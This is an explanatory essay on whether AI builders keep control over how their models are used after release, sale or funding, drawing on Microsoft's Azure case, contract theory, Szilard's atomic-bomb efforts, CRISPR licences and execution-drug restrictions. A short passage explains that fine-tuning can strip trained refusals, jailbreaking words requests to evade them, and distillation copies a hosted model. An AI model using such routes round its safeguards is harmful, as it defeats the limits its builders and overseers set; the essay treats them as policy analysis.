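# Whether the builders of a powerful AI can control its use after release, sale or funding

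## What it means to control an AI system after handing it over

The company or people who build an AI system usually set rules for how others may use it. These rules are harder to enforce once a customer, an investor or a government holds the system or has power over the company that built it.

Microsoft forbids customers to use its cloud and AI services for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls recorded in mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Seven weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

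### Forbidding, seeing and stopping

Control can mean the power to forbid a use, to see it, or to stop it. Microsoft had these three powers to very different degrees. It had forbidden the use in the terms of service that bind all its customers.

Microsoft could see little of how Israel's Unit 8200 used Azure, its cloud service. The company does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation, so its reviewers worked from its own records, such as financial statements and internal messages. An earlier review, which Microsoft (2025) announced in May, drew on interviews with dozens of employees and found no breach of the terms. Yet the unit had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022 (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked *The Guardian*, some of whose sources had information that Microsoft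 could not get without breaking its privacy promises. Microsoft also cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what happens in the Israeli defense ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance when it stopped supplying the unit, but it is doubtful that this ended the surveillance itself. Israeli officials told the press that the unit had expected the cut-off and had backed up its data beforehand. They had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* also cites press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

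### Where the model runs

Builders can easily forbid a use of their system by writing a sentence into the licence. Whether they can see or stop that use depends mostly on where the system runs, and describing that requires a few terms.

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the builder controls, and customers send requests through a website or programming interface. A host can monitor usage, investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out. Safeguards are technical limits on what a model will do, either refusals that the builder trains into it or filters on requests and answers.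 Once somebody downloads the weights, the builder loses all these powers over that copy. Hosting lets the builder see how a model is used, but a host may promise not to look, as Microsoft did in the Israeli case.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence says about use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples, and Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of a model that customers reach through a programming interface. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition, reproduced in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025), requires that people may use an open source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, so a model whose licence forbids even one use does not qualify. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience project, fails this test because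 its makers put the weights, data and code online with restrictions on use.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It usually costs far less than the original training, and it can give the model a new skill or remove a refusal that the builder trained in. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) names it as one of two ways round built-in safeguards. The other is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. It doesn't require access to the original weights, so hosting is only a partial defence. A customer who collects enough answers can pass some of the hosted model's abilities to their own model, which the builder cannot shut off.

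### How builders lose hold, and what they can do about it

Four kinds of handover put these powers at risk. Taking money is the least visible, because the system stays where it was and only control of the builder changes. A funder (an investor, donor, acquiring company or state whose money the builder depends on) may get votes or board seats, or may be able to refuse the next payment. The company can still forbid, see and stop uses of the system, but the people who wrote its rules may no longer decide how it uses those powers.

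When a builder sells an AI system, the contract and the place where the model runs determine which powers the builder keeps and which the customer gets. A state is an unusual customer because it also makes the law and can punish a supplier that refuses its terms. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic remained shut out of US military contracts in September 2026 after a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon.

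A builder that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use or rescind access. These losses are two of the five distinctive properties of open-weight models that Kapoor and colleagues listed in 2024 and that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats. The other three are the reasons people want such models: more people can get them, adapt them and run them on their own machines. Others can still do some monitoring. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) assigns customer checks and usage monitoring to the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them. It also describes watermarks in the weights, which allow someone to identify a copy even after modification but not to switch it off.

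Last, someone may steal the model's weights or copy the model by training another one on its outputs, which is called distillation. A thief with the weights can do whatever a downloader can, while someone who distills the model can do less. Neither has agreed to anything, so the builder has no contract with them to enforce.

Builders have five means of keeping some control:

- In a contract or licence, the user accepts restrictions on use, and the builder can go to court if the user breaks them.
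- Hosting keeps the weights on the builder's machines, where the builder can watch requests and close accounts.
- Safeguards make the model refuse certain requests, or block its answers, whoever is asking.
- Company structure settles who can overrule the people who set the rules, for instance by giving a non-profit board the deciding votes.
- Public law reaches people with whom the builder has no agreement, because a legislature can forbid a use to everyone and leave enforcement to the state.

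### Who decides what the contract left out

Contracts are the most common of these means, but even a carefully drafted contract cannot cover everything that might happen. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and the standard theory of them comes from *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986). The paper divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties spell out, and residual rights of control, which let their holder decide whatever the contract leaves open. Because spelling out rights is costly, one party often does better to buy all the residual rights, and the paper defines ownership as that purchase.

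In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. News then arrives that would make a second print run profitable, but the contract doesn't provide for one. Whoever owns the printing press gets to decide whether to print more.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) narrows the idea further. In its model, an owner's only right is to exclude other people from the asset, but that right can influence what they do without any orders being given. Suppose a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to one rich customer, and only on a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An even three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the lessons cost, so the chef never learns the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper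 can be replaced and has no part in the bargaining. The chef then gets half, or 120, which makes the lessons worthwhile. Staff at an AI company are in roughly the same position. Much of their skill is worth most when they can use particular weights and computers, so they have reason to please whoever can lock them out.

Suppose a builder supplies a model to a government ministry. The contract forbids using it for mass surveillance of civilians or in weapons that fire without a human decision. A year later, officials want the model to read the ministry's personnel files and score its staff for political loyalty. Nobody foresaw this use, and neither prohibition covers it.

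If the builder hosts the model and the contract doesn't cover other uses, the builder decides whether to allow the loyalty scores, and can close the account if the officials persist. If the weights are on the ministry's own servers, the officials can carry on even if the builder objects. The builder may still own the copyright, but it can't block access to those servers. If the builder hosts the model but an investor who wants the ministry's business holds most of the votes in the company, the investor can replace any manager who refuses, and the loyalty scores go ahead.

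For Grossman and Hart, an owner keeps only the rights it has not given away, and a builder can give away all its remaining rights in one line by agreeing to "any lawful use" apart from the two exceptions. If the loyalty scoring was lawful, such a builder could still physically switch it off, but doing so would break the contract. Grossman and Hart's definition also leaves out any right that a government or another party, such as a thief, has "taken by force".

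*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) explains why funders ask for control and not just a share of the profits. Hart imagines a coal mine that needs money, whose investor worries that the manager will divert earnings or follow a strategy the investor dislikes. No contract can rule out every way of doing this, so the investor wants votes. Giving up votes is a risk for the manager, who may have a vision for the company that a ruthless profit-maximiser would scrap. A founder's refusal to sell for certain uses looks like that kind of vision. Hart cites Kaplan and Strömberg's study of venture capital deals, in which investors often gained control when the firm did badly and gave much of it up when the firm did well. If AI companies sign similar deals, a restriction that costs revenue is most at risk when the company is short of money.

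Customers can also depend on suppliers. Hart's main example is a power plant next to a coal mine. The plant relies on the mine, so if the contract leaves something out, such as how much ash the coal may contain, the mine's owner can charge heavily to settle it in the plant's favour. A plant owner who expects this may buy the mine, or build some distance from several mines instead of next to one. A government that relies on a hosted model is in the plant's position. Berger warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, particularly foreign ones. Each cutoff probably makes the next customer less willing to accept an arrangement in which anyone can cut it off.

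Weights do not fit the theory perfectly. Unlike a printing press, they can be in many places at once, and each holder can exclude everyone else from their own copy. The economists also assume that both sides can see what the contract left out. Microsoft could not see what its customer was storing, and no one can exercise a right to decide about a use they never hear of.

### Steering early or late

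Control is difficult partly because the parties have to sign before anyone knows much. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980, and it is now called Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, changing course is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. Later the harms are plain, but "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

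The delay is as much social as technical. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and that groups form with an interest in keeping it in use. In the example above, the ministry becomes such a group once its departments use the model for their daily work, as does the builder once it depends on the ministry's fees.

Publishing weights reduces the dilemma to a single decision, which the builder makes when it knows least and can never reverse. Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring correctable decisions. Staged release, in which a builder opens access gradually and watches what happens at each step, follows that advice closely, and so does hosting. But Collingridge also preferred many small units to dependence on a few very large ones, and open-weight models fit that preference better than a handful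 of hosts.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge aimed to give people whom innovation usually excludes more say over technology, at the expense of incumbent interests. A large AI company is an incumbent, so someone could fully accept Collingridge's dilemma and still conclude that the builder is the wrong party to direct the technology.

### Three views and five disputed points

Some people think that control passes to whoever pays for a technology and commands its use, and that a builder's conditions last only until somebody powerful objects. Others think that conditions can stay in force after the handover if the builder chooses the right legal and technical means. Still others doubt that builders should have final authority over a technology's use, even if their conditions hold, because nobody elected them.

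How well the conditions hold is mostly a question of fact. The disagreement is about five points: whether licence terms bind people the builder never meets; whether safeguards keep working once others can copy the model; whether founders' conditions remain in force once investors, donors and buyers are involved; whether a builder can refuse a government; and whether a builder can see what a customer is doing in time to stop it.

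## The view that control passes to whoever pays and commands

According to this view, inventors can steer a powerful technology only while it is cheap and few people care about it. Once a government or a rich investor takes it seriously, that party pays for it, gives the orders and decides how it is used, and the inventors have little influence. The best evidence comes from the physicists who made the atomic bomb possible, above all Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who spent twelve years trying to control the consequences of an idea he had in 1933. Few builders have had a better chance of keeping a say by persuasion than Szilard, who saw the danger years before most of his colleagues and whose friend Albert Einstein could get a letter read to the president.

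### The patent

Szilard fled Berlin in the spring of 1933 and settled in London. That autumn he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might work. A neutron hits an atom and makes it release two neutrons, which hit two more atoms, and the doubling continues until it has released a huge amount of energy. He applied for a patent the next year. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart calls patenting the only way a scientist could then restrict the use of his work.

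Szilard wanted to keep the patent secret, which meant giving up ownership and assigning it to the British government. The army showed no interest, so in 1936 he gave it to the Admiralty, which ran the navy.

The patent changed almost nothing. The historian Alex Wellerstein says in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014) that Szilard never expected a patent to stop German scientists. He hoped that the officials who examined it would pay for research, but they didn't. This was partly understandable, since the patent described what would happen if some element released extra neutrons, and nobody knew of one that did. *William Lanouette's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2014), with Szilard's biographer, recounts that Szilard gave up in December 1938 and wrote to the Admiralty that it no longer needed to keep the patent secret. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom that same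 month, and he had to cable the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the US bomb programme, wanted Szilard to sign his chain-reaction patent over to the army for nothing. Szilard asked for several thousand dollars in expenses. The project took him off its payroll during the dispute, then paid, and he signed. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, allows that British ownership of the idea might have mattered if the technology had developed much more slowly, but patent law turned out to be irrelevant with the world at war.

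### The secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940

Secrecy worked better because it needed only a few laboratories to agree. After the discovery in Berlin, physicists still did not know whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Enrico Fermi was measuring this at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard had moved. Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep the results quiet.

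In March 1939 Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, argued with Fermi about publication. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted that he was outnumbered and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Leading British physicists promised to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted the plan could work but went along with it.

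Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused to join the pact. His team believed in open science, and they feared losing credit and funding to anyone who published first. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they could tell, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom, which ended the agreement for everybody. Weart traces the start of official uranium research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to that paper.

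Szilard tried again in 1940, with war under way in Europe. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. By then Fermi had found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper explaining how a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, that would be much easier to turn into a bomb.

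The next month two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium without realising what it meant. The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, to set up a committee that screened American papers on fission before publication, without any government involvement. For a short time the builders did decide among themselves which of their findings the rest of the world could read.

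It is less clear that withholding the graphite result kept a bomb from anyone. Weart thought that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German physicists tested graphite in January 1941, decided that it absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) cast doubt on this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values and found that the German graphite was in fact unsuitable. It contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any graphite in Fermi's experiments. American manufacturers had an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and Germany had nothing like it. A German army review of February 1942 mentioned the boron and concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.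 The Germans could have learned from Fermi's paper that pure graphite would work, but they still would not have had any.

The plutonium secret did not last long either. According to Ord, German physicists reached the same theory in July 1940, two months after Turner wrote to Szilard. The secret lasted longer with the Soviet Union, whose scientists learned of plutonium only in 1943, from spies.

Wellerstein thinks the secrecy campaign was the most important thing Szilard did, because it created lasting institutions. Scientists first censored themselves, then journals did it for them, and then a civilian government agency took over. The physicists had expected the arrangement to be temporary, but by 1943 the army controlled it and used it to stop them from discussing the bomb with outsiders and often with one another.

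### The Einstein letter and the money

Szilard drafted the letter of 2 August 1939 in which Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He also sent a supplement proposing a go-between for the government and the physicists. Zachary Lerangis, in Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, reads this as Szilard putting himself forward for the job. Roosevelt instead set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, who had worked in government research for forty years. The committee promised the physicists $6,000.

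By the spring of 1940 the government's money had not come. Szilard drafted another letter for Einstein, telling the White House that Szilard would publish a paper on how a chain reaction could work unless the funds arrived. He could make this threat because he was still free to publish the paper. The funds arrived soon afterwards, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. Lanouette calls this blackmail. The evidence that it worked is mostly the timing, but it is the clearest case in the story of a builder getting something from the government by threatening it.

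The programme grew for reasons other than the Einstein letter. In 1941 British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, but Briggs filed their report without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British project, flew to the United States to ask what had happened to it and won over some influential Americans. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the government's wartime research agency, then took the matter to Roosevelt. Wellerstein doubts that the letter changed the date of the first bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard* is closer to the popular version, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

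According to Ord, the United States spent about 15 million dollars in the first three years of official work and about 1.8 billion in the three years after September 1942. The project employed 125,000 people at its peak. About two thirds of the money went on building plants, and 8 per cent went on all the scientific work.

The physicists lost influence as the government took control. In 1939 they decided by vote whether to publish. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved all decisions about the bomb's use for himself and a few senior officials, and Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss or even consider policy. After the army took over in 1942, Groves tried to have Szilard interned as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. The Secretary of War refused, so Groves had Szilard followed.

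Roosevelt shut the scientists out of the decision about a year before the heavy spending began, so money alone can't explain their exclusion. He probably lost interest in sharing the decision when he understood its importance, and the budget followed from the same judgement. The spending mattered later, because it made the scientists a small part of a very large organisation and gave officials a reason to want results.

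### The race argument

The scientists had bargaining power because, as Ord points out, none of the warring countries could have found many more first-rate physicists at any price. A group of them could have threatened to stop work unless they got a say in how the bomb was used. They made no such threat, mainly because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

In the 1940 memorandum that started Britain's atomic bomb programme, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, argued that there was no effective shelter against such a bomb, so the best reply to a German one was the threat of another. They wanted Britain to build the bomb quickly even if it never intended to attack with it. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, describes fear of a German bomb as the first motive for the work in both Britain and the United States.

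The Americans did not know that the German army had handed its uranium research to the education ministry in 1942, just as their own programme was expanding. After the war Einstein said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing." Frisch continued to defend the decision, saying that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists were very probably working on it too. Einstein was judging with hindsight, while Frisch was judging by what they could have known at the time.

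On that narrower question, Ord agrees with Frisch. Germany took fission seriously early on, and it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. But Ord also thinks signs of American work sped up the German programme a little. Not knowing what a rival is doing can be just as harmful. In 1943, some leading physicists in the American project began theoretical work on poisoning an enemy's food with radioactive material because they feared Germany might be preparing to do the same.

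The argument that a worse party would otherwise win left the builders without leverage, because anyone who believes it cannot credibly threaten to stop. It also led them to help without conditions. Many of them saw the atomic bomb as a defence against a German one, but no agreement limited it to that purpose, so the American government kept what Grossman and Hart call the residual rights. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for the project, but the work continued with Japan as the target.

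### Bohr, the Franck Report and the petition

Bohr began trying to influence policy a year before the German surrender. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and to bring it into a joint system of control to prevent an arms race among the three countries. According to Ord, Bohr persuaded Roosevelt in 1944, and Roosevelt sent him to Churchill, who rejected the idea outright. That September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched. Ord judges that the plan had little downside, since Soviet spies were already collecting the secrets, though nobody can say whether it would have prevented the Cold War.

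Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945, arguing that the bomb would matter far more after the war than during it. The CERN Courier recounts that Einstein wrote to the president again to ask him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April. The Truman White House sent Szilard to South Carolina to see James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Byrnes told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars, and that the bomb would make Russia "more manageable" in Eastern Europe. Byrnes later wrote of Szilard that "his desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me."

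Szilard asked a senior official not to use a finished weapon, and the official replied partly by citing its cost. This exchange is the most direct evidence that paying for a technology affects how people use it. Ord calls the cost a terrible reason and adds that nobody knows how much it influenced the final decision.

In June a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate, sent the Secretary of War a report recommending that the United States demonstrate the bomb before using it in combat. Szilard helped write it. The Franck Report had little effect, partly because the government also consulted four physicists of its own, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They considered various kinds of demonstration and reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender.

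In July Szilard made his last attempt, petitioning Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been given full surrender terms and refused them, and to weigh the risk of an arms race. Ord counts 70 signatures on the petition, while Lanouette gives 155 from Chicago and the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Oppenheimer would not let it circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard agreed to send it through army channels, and Truman never saw it. The army had meanwhile polled scientists on the project, and 83 per cent favoured a demonstration of some kind. After the bombing of Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition in the journal *Science*, but Groves stamped it secret, and it did not appear until 1963.

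The scientists disagreed with one another, so the state did not simply overrule them. Truman's officials could always find eminent physicists who supported their plans, or who at least thought that policy was none of their business. A builder who wants to set conditions needs the support of the other builders, and Szilard never won it during the war.

Szilard had more success a few months later. Congress was considering the May-Johnson Bill, which would have left atomic energy in the army's hands. He and many colleagues campaigned against it, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. *President's Message*, from the Federation of American Scientists, which some of them founded, acknowledges that they did not get international control. The scientists had no more power over any actual bomb than in July 1945, but they could now speak in public while Congress was still undecided.

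### Three readings of the same history

In 2015 Katja Grace studied whether Szilard had really foreseen a danger and reduced it. Her conclusions, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarises in *New report*, are mixed. Szilard correctly predicted the bomb. It isn't clear whether he meant his patent to hide the idea or to attract the military, but it did neither. His secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project on average, though this may not have mattered, since that project fell far behind for other reasons. These conclusions suggest that his foresight was useful mostly in the early years, when he had only to persuade other physicists.

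Lerangis and Samo Burja, who studied the same events together, draw the harsher conclusion that prestige, expertise and access to leaders are not enough, and that anyone who wants to influence decisions reliably has to be the person who makes them. Lerangis contrasts Szilard with Bush, who had moved to Washington before the war, learned how it worked and lined up allies in the army, Congress and the White House. When Bush asked Roosevelt to approve a new research agency in 1940, the meeting took less than ten minutes.

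Bush's example shows how to get control of a technology's development, but not how to control its use. During the war he pressed the Secretary of War to accept international control of the bomb, and in September 1945 he warned Truman that a secret arms race could lead to "a very unhappy world". He lost that argument, as Szilard and Bohr had. So either institutional power isn't enough, or the lesson is that only the person who makes the final decision can count on getting their way, which is nearly true by definition. Scientific advisers without formal power have also had successes. A generation later, the biologist Matthew Meselson helped persuade the US government to give up biological weapons.

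Ord finds that individuals mattered a great deal, sometimes shifting the date of a working bomb by a year or more, as Oliphant may have done by getting on a plane. He doubts that their influence did good overall. The scientists understood the major issues and won some notable successes, but their technical work also helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the detailed design, and Soviet spies collected about 10,000 pages in all. Estimates of the time this saved range from one to two years.

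These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Burja and Lerangis focus mainly on who decided how the bomb was used, a decision over which its builders had almost no influence. Grace and Ord also consider how quickly the bomb was built and who else got one. A few individuals did affect those outcomes, including some who broke their employer's rules. The American government's money and authority let it decide what to do with its own bombs, but did not keep other countries from getting them.

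### How far the bomb resembles AI

The bomb was a wartime weapon that one state funded and kept secret, whereas AI is a commercial product with many private funders, and only some of its uses are military. Ord himself warns against treating the history as a map, since new technologies may come from competing companies in peacetime.

Today's AI builders have some advantages over Szilard. He had a patent, which he gave away, while the government owned the factories and the bombs. An AI company that hosts its own model still has what its customers want. It also usually has many customers, so losing one need not ruin it, whereas the Manhattan Project had only one possible buyer. Employees of an AI company can resign and join a competitor, or go to the press, though confidentiality agreements may limit what they say. Szilard, who was not an American citizen until 1943, could have been interned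 for speaking out.

Competition weakens AI builders' power to control use by refusing to supply it. The Americans would have struggled to replace Fermi and his best colleagues if they had walked out in 1943, but when an AI company turns down a customer, a rival may be able to supply something similar within weeks. The race argument is also harder to escape. In the 1940s it had a natural end, the defeat of Germany, and some scientists changed their minds then. Commercial competition has no such end, and there will nearly always be another company or country that a builder can describe as worse.

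An AI model is also easier to copy than an atomic bomb. Someone who steals the model's weights has the finished product, whereas the Soviet Union, even with Fuchs's documents, needed four more years and an enormous industrial effort to test a bomb.

Investors have less power over a builder than a wartime government does, because they cannot classify a petition or have an employee interned. But they expect a return, so a builder who relies on them faces pressure every year to use the technology. Byrnes's remark about the two billion dollars suggests how hard it is to leave an expensive technology unused even when nobody needs to make a profit.

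Perhaps the most important difference is that in 1943 one government paid for the work, gave the orders and owned the result. With AI, these roles are often divided among investors, governments and the company itself. A company may be able to refuse a government if its investors and other customers support it, or refuse an investor if the law supports it. If investors, customers and governments all want the same thing, the company's position is much closer to Szilard's.

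## The view that conditions can travel with a technology

By 1945 Szilard had nothing that the army still needed. Supporters of the second view cite the makers of some later technologies, who had more leverage because their customers needed a steady supply of a product or permission to sell one. These supporters accept that a contract term alone stops nobody, but they think a condition can last for years if the user would lose something by breaking it.

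The two best examples offered by supporters of this view are the gene-editing licences of the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, and drug companies' refusal to supply American execution chambers. Neither is a complete success. Two other cases, a nuclear reactor that Canada supplied to India and an encryption program called PGP, went much worse.

### Gene-editing licences

CRISPR is a method of cutting DNA at a chosen point to change a gene. The Broad holds important patents on it, so companies often need a licence from the Broad to sell products made with CRISPR, and the Broad decides what the licence allows.

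Issi Rozen explains in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* why the Broad's farming licences exclude three uses. The first is gene drives, which spread a new gene through an entire wild species. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it could also disrupt ecosystems. The second is sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. The third is tobacco, because smoking is harmful, though licensees may still use the plant for basic research or to make other products. The Broad also refuses to license human germline editing, which changes eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that later generations would inherit.

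Monsanto took the first farming licence in 2016 and accepted limits on all three uses, as The Scientist's *Monsanto Buys Rights to CRISPR* reported. The restrictions then spread to patents that the Broad didn't own. DuPont Pioneer, another seed company, controlled some of the other CRISPR patents that farming companies needed, and it agreed with the Broad to license their patents together. According to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*, the joint licence has the same three exclusions, so a company that wants the convenience of a single licence has to accept them. A similar arrangement with the laboratory supplier MilliporeSigma rules out clinical germline editing.

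A licensee that breaks the terms can lose the licence, and selling the product without one can infringe the patents. Courts in disputes over patented seeds have faced the separate question of whether a restriction also binds a farmer who buys the finished seed.

There is no well-known case of a company breaking the Broad's exclusions, but it's hard to tell how much the licences had to do with that. The Broad was mostly asking companies to give up things they had no firm plans to sell. Nobody had sold sterile seeds commercially in the thirty years since the idea appeared, and a United Nations body had recommended a moratorium on them in 2000. Rozen also notes that US agencies already oversee many of the issues the exclusions cover.

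The licences also don't reach most scientists. The Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* reports more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014, but universities and other non-profits don't need a written licence for research. They can order the materials from Addgene, a non-profit repository. Addgene has sent out more than 75,000 plasmids (small rings of DNA) and reagents, according to the Broad Institute's *Information about licensing CRISPR systems, including for clinical use*.

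*The rise of the ethical license*, by Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, describes Chinese experiments on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. One team gave such embryos a variant of the CCR5 gene that protects against HIV. In 2018 another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls after editing the same gene in their embryos. The Broad's refusal to license germline editing had not stopped him, but a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

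### Execution drugs

The drug makers had customers who badly wanted their products for the forbidden use, executing prisoners. Most American executions are by lethal injection, and until 2009 nearly all of them used the same three drugs: sodium thiopental to make the prisoner unconscious, a second drug to paralyse him and a third to stop his heart. Drug companies make these drugs for hospitals. Hospira, the only American maker of sodium thiopental, stopped producing it in 2011 after controversy over executions. States replaced it with pentobarbital, which a Danish company, Lundbeck, sold under the name Nembutal as an emergency treatment for epilepsy.

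Lundbeck first wrote to governors and prison departments in 16 states, asking them not to use its drug pentobarbital in executions, but they ignored it, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Lethal injection drug access could put executions on hold*. In the summer of 2011 it replaced its several distributors with one, began reviewing every order and refused orders from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. Each buyer had to sign a form promising not to resell the drug without Lundbeck's written permission. Lundbeck said in a press release that it had never sold directly to prisons and so "can't make guarantees" (reproduced in Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse*, 2011). Its chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, told reporters that the company would act against any distributor who broke the agreement (Corrections1).

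That December Lundbeck sold its rights in the drug to an American company, Akorn, which agreed in writing not to sell it for executions, so the condition passed to the new owner along with the drug.

The restriction took time to have an effect because states had already bought supplies of pentobarbital, which expires after about 18 months. Texas had enough for the seven executions it had scheduled for 2012. Oklahoma had over 60 people on its death row and enough of the drug for three more executions.

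Other companies did the same, and Pfizer was the last to do so, in May 2016, the year after it bought Hospira. Pfizer (2016) restricted seven products to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, who had to agree not to resell them to prisons for executions. Government buyers had to certify that the drugs were for patients, and Pfizer promised to monitor where they went. Lain (2026) explains in *Lethal Injection Then and Now* that Pfizer's decision left prisons with no legal way to get the big manufacturers' drugs for executions.

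These refusals cost the companies very little. Nembutal made up less than one per cent of Lundbeck's sales, and prisons buy only a few vials at a time. The companies had a commercial reason to refuse as well as a moral one, because a reputation for killing people is bad for a medicine. "That's bad for business," Robert Dunham of the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group, told Prison Legal News.

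### How the states responded

The states looked for other suppliers. Many turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order. *Rise of Execution Secrecy* (2015) points out that these pharmacies answer mainly to state regulators rather than the federal Food and Drug Administration, so a state could regulate the same pharmacy it bought from. Other states bought abroad. *Behind the Curtain* (Konrad, 2018) describes illegal imports from a sham pharmacy in a London shop with a "driving academy" sign.

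States also made it harder for drug companies to find out how prisons had obtained their drugs. Konrad counts thirteen states that passed new secrecy laws between January 2011 and 2018. Of the seventeen states that carried out lethal injections in that period, all but one withheld information about where the drugs came from. A manufacturer can't punish a distributor if it doesn't know which one supplied the prison.

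Some states deceived suppliers, and going to court did not reliably help the suppliers. Arkansas bought a paralysing drug from the distributor McKesson, which later said that the state had misled it about the purpose. On 19 April 2017, McKesson won a court order barring Arkansas from using the drug (McKesson 2017), but the state's supreme court suspended the order the next day. Arkansas executed four men that month. A lawyer for the state argued that McKesson had made a mistake but "cannot unwind the transaction" (Press Herald).

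Alvogen, which made a sedative that Nevada planned to use in an execution, did better in 2018. In April it had written to Nevada officials opposing the use of its products in executions. In July a judge halted the execution of Scott Dozier, ruling that the letter gave Alvogen a reasonable chance of winning its lawsuit, as PBS's *Nevada judge halts execution after objections from drug company* reported. That September she found that the state had obtained the sedative through "subterfuge". Nevada eventually agreed to return the unused drugs for a refund, though by then they had expired, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmakers Drop Lawsuit as Nevada Returns Unused Execution Drugs* (2020). The letter helped because Nevada could not claim afterwards that it hadn't known of Alvogen's objection. It also helped that the judge acted before the state used the drug. In Arkansas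 the executions went ahead, and a later win for the distributor could not have undone them.

Other states changed how they execute prisoners. Alabama carried out the world's first execution by nitrogen gas in 2024. In 2025, Louisiana also used nitrogen, and South Carolina brought back the firing squad.

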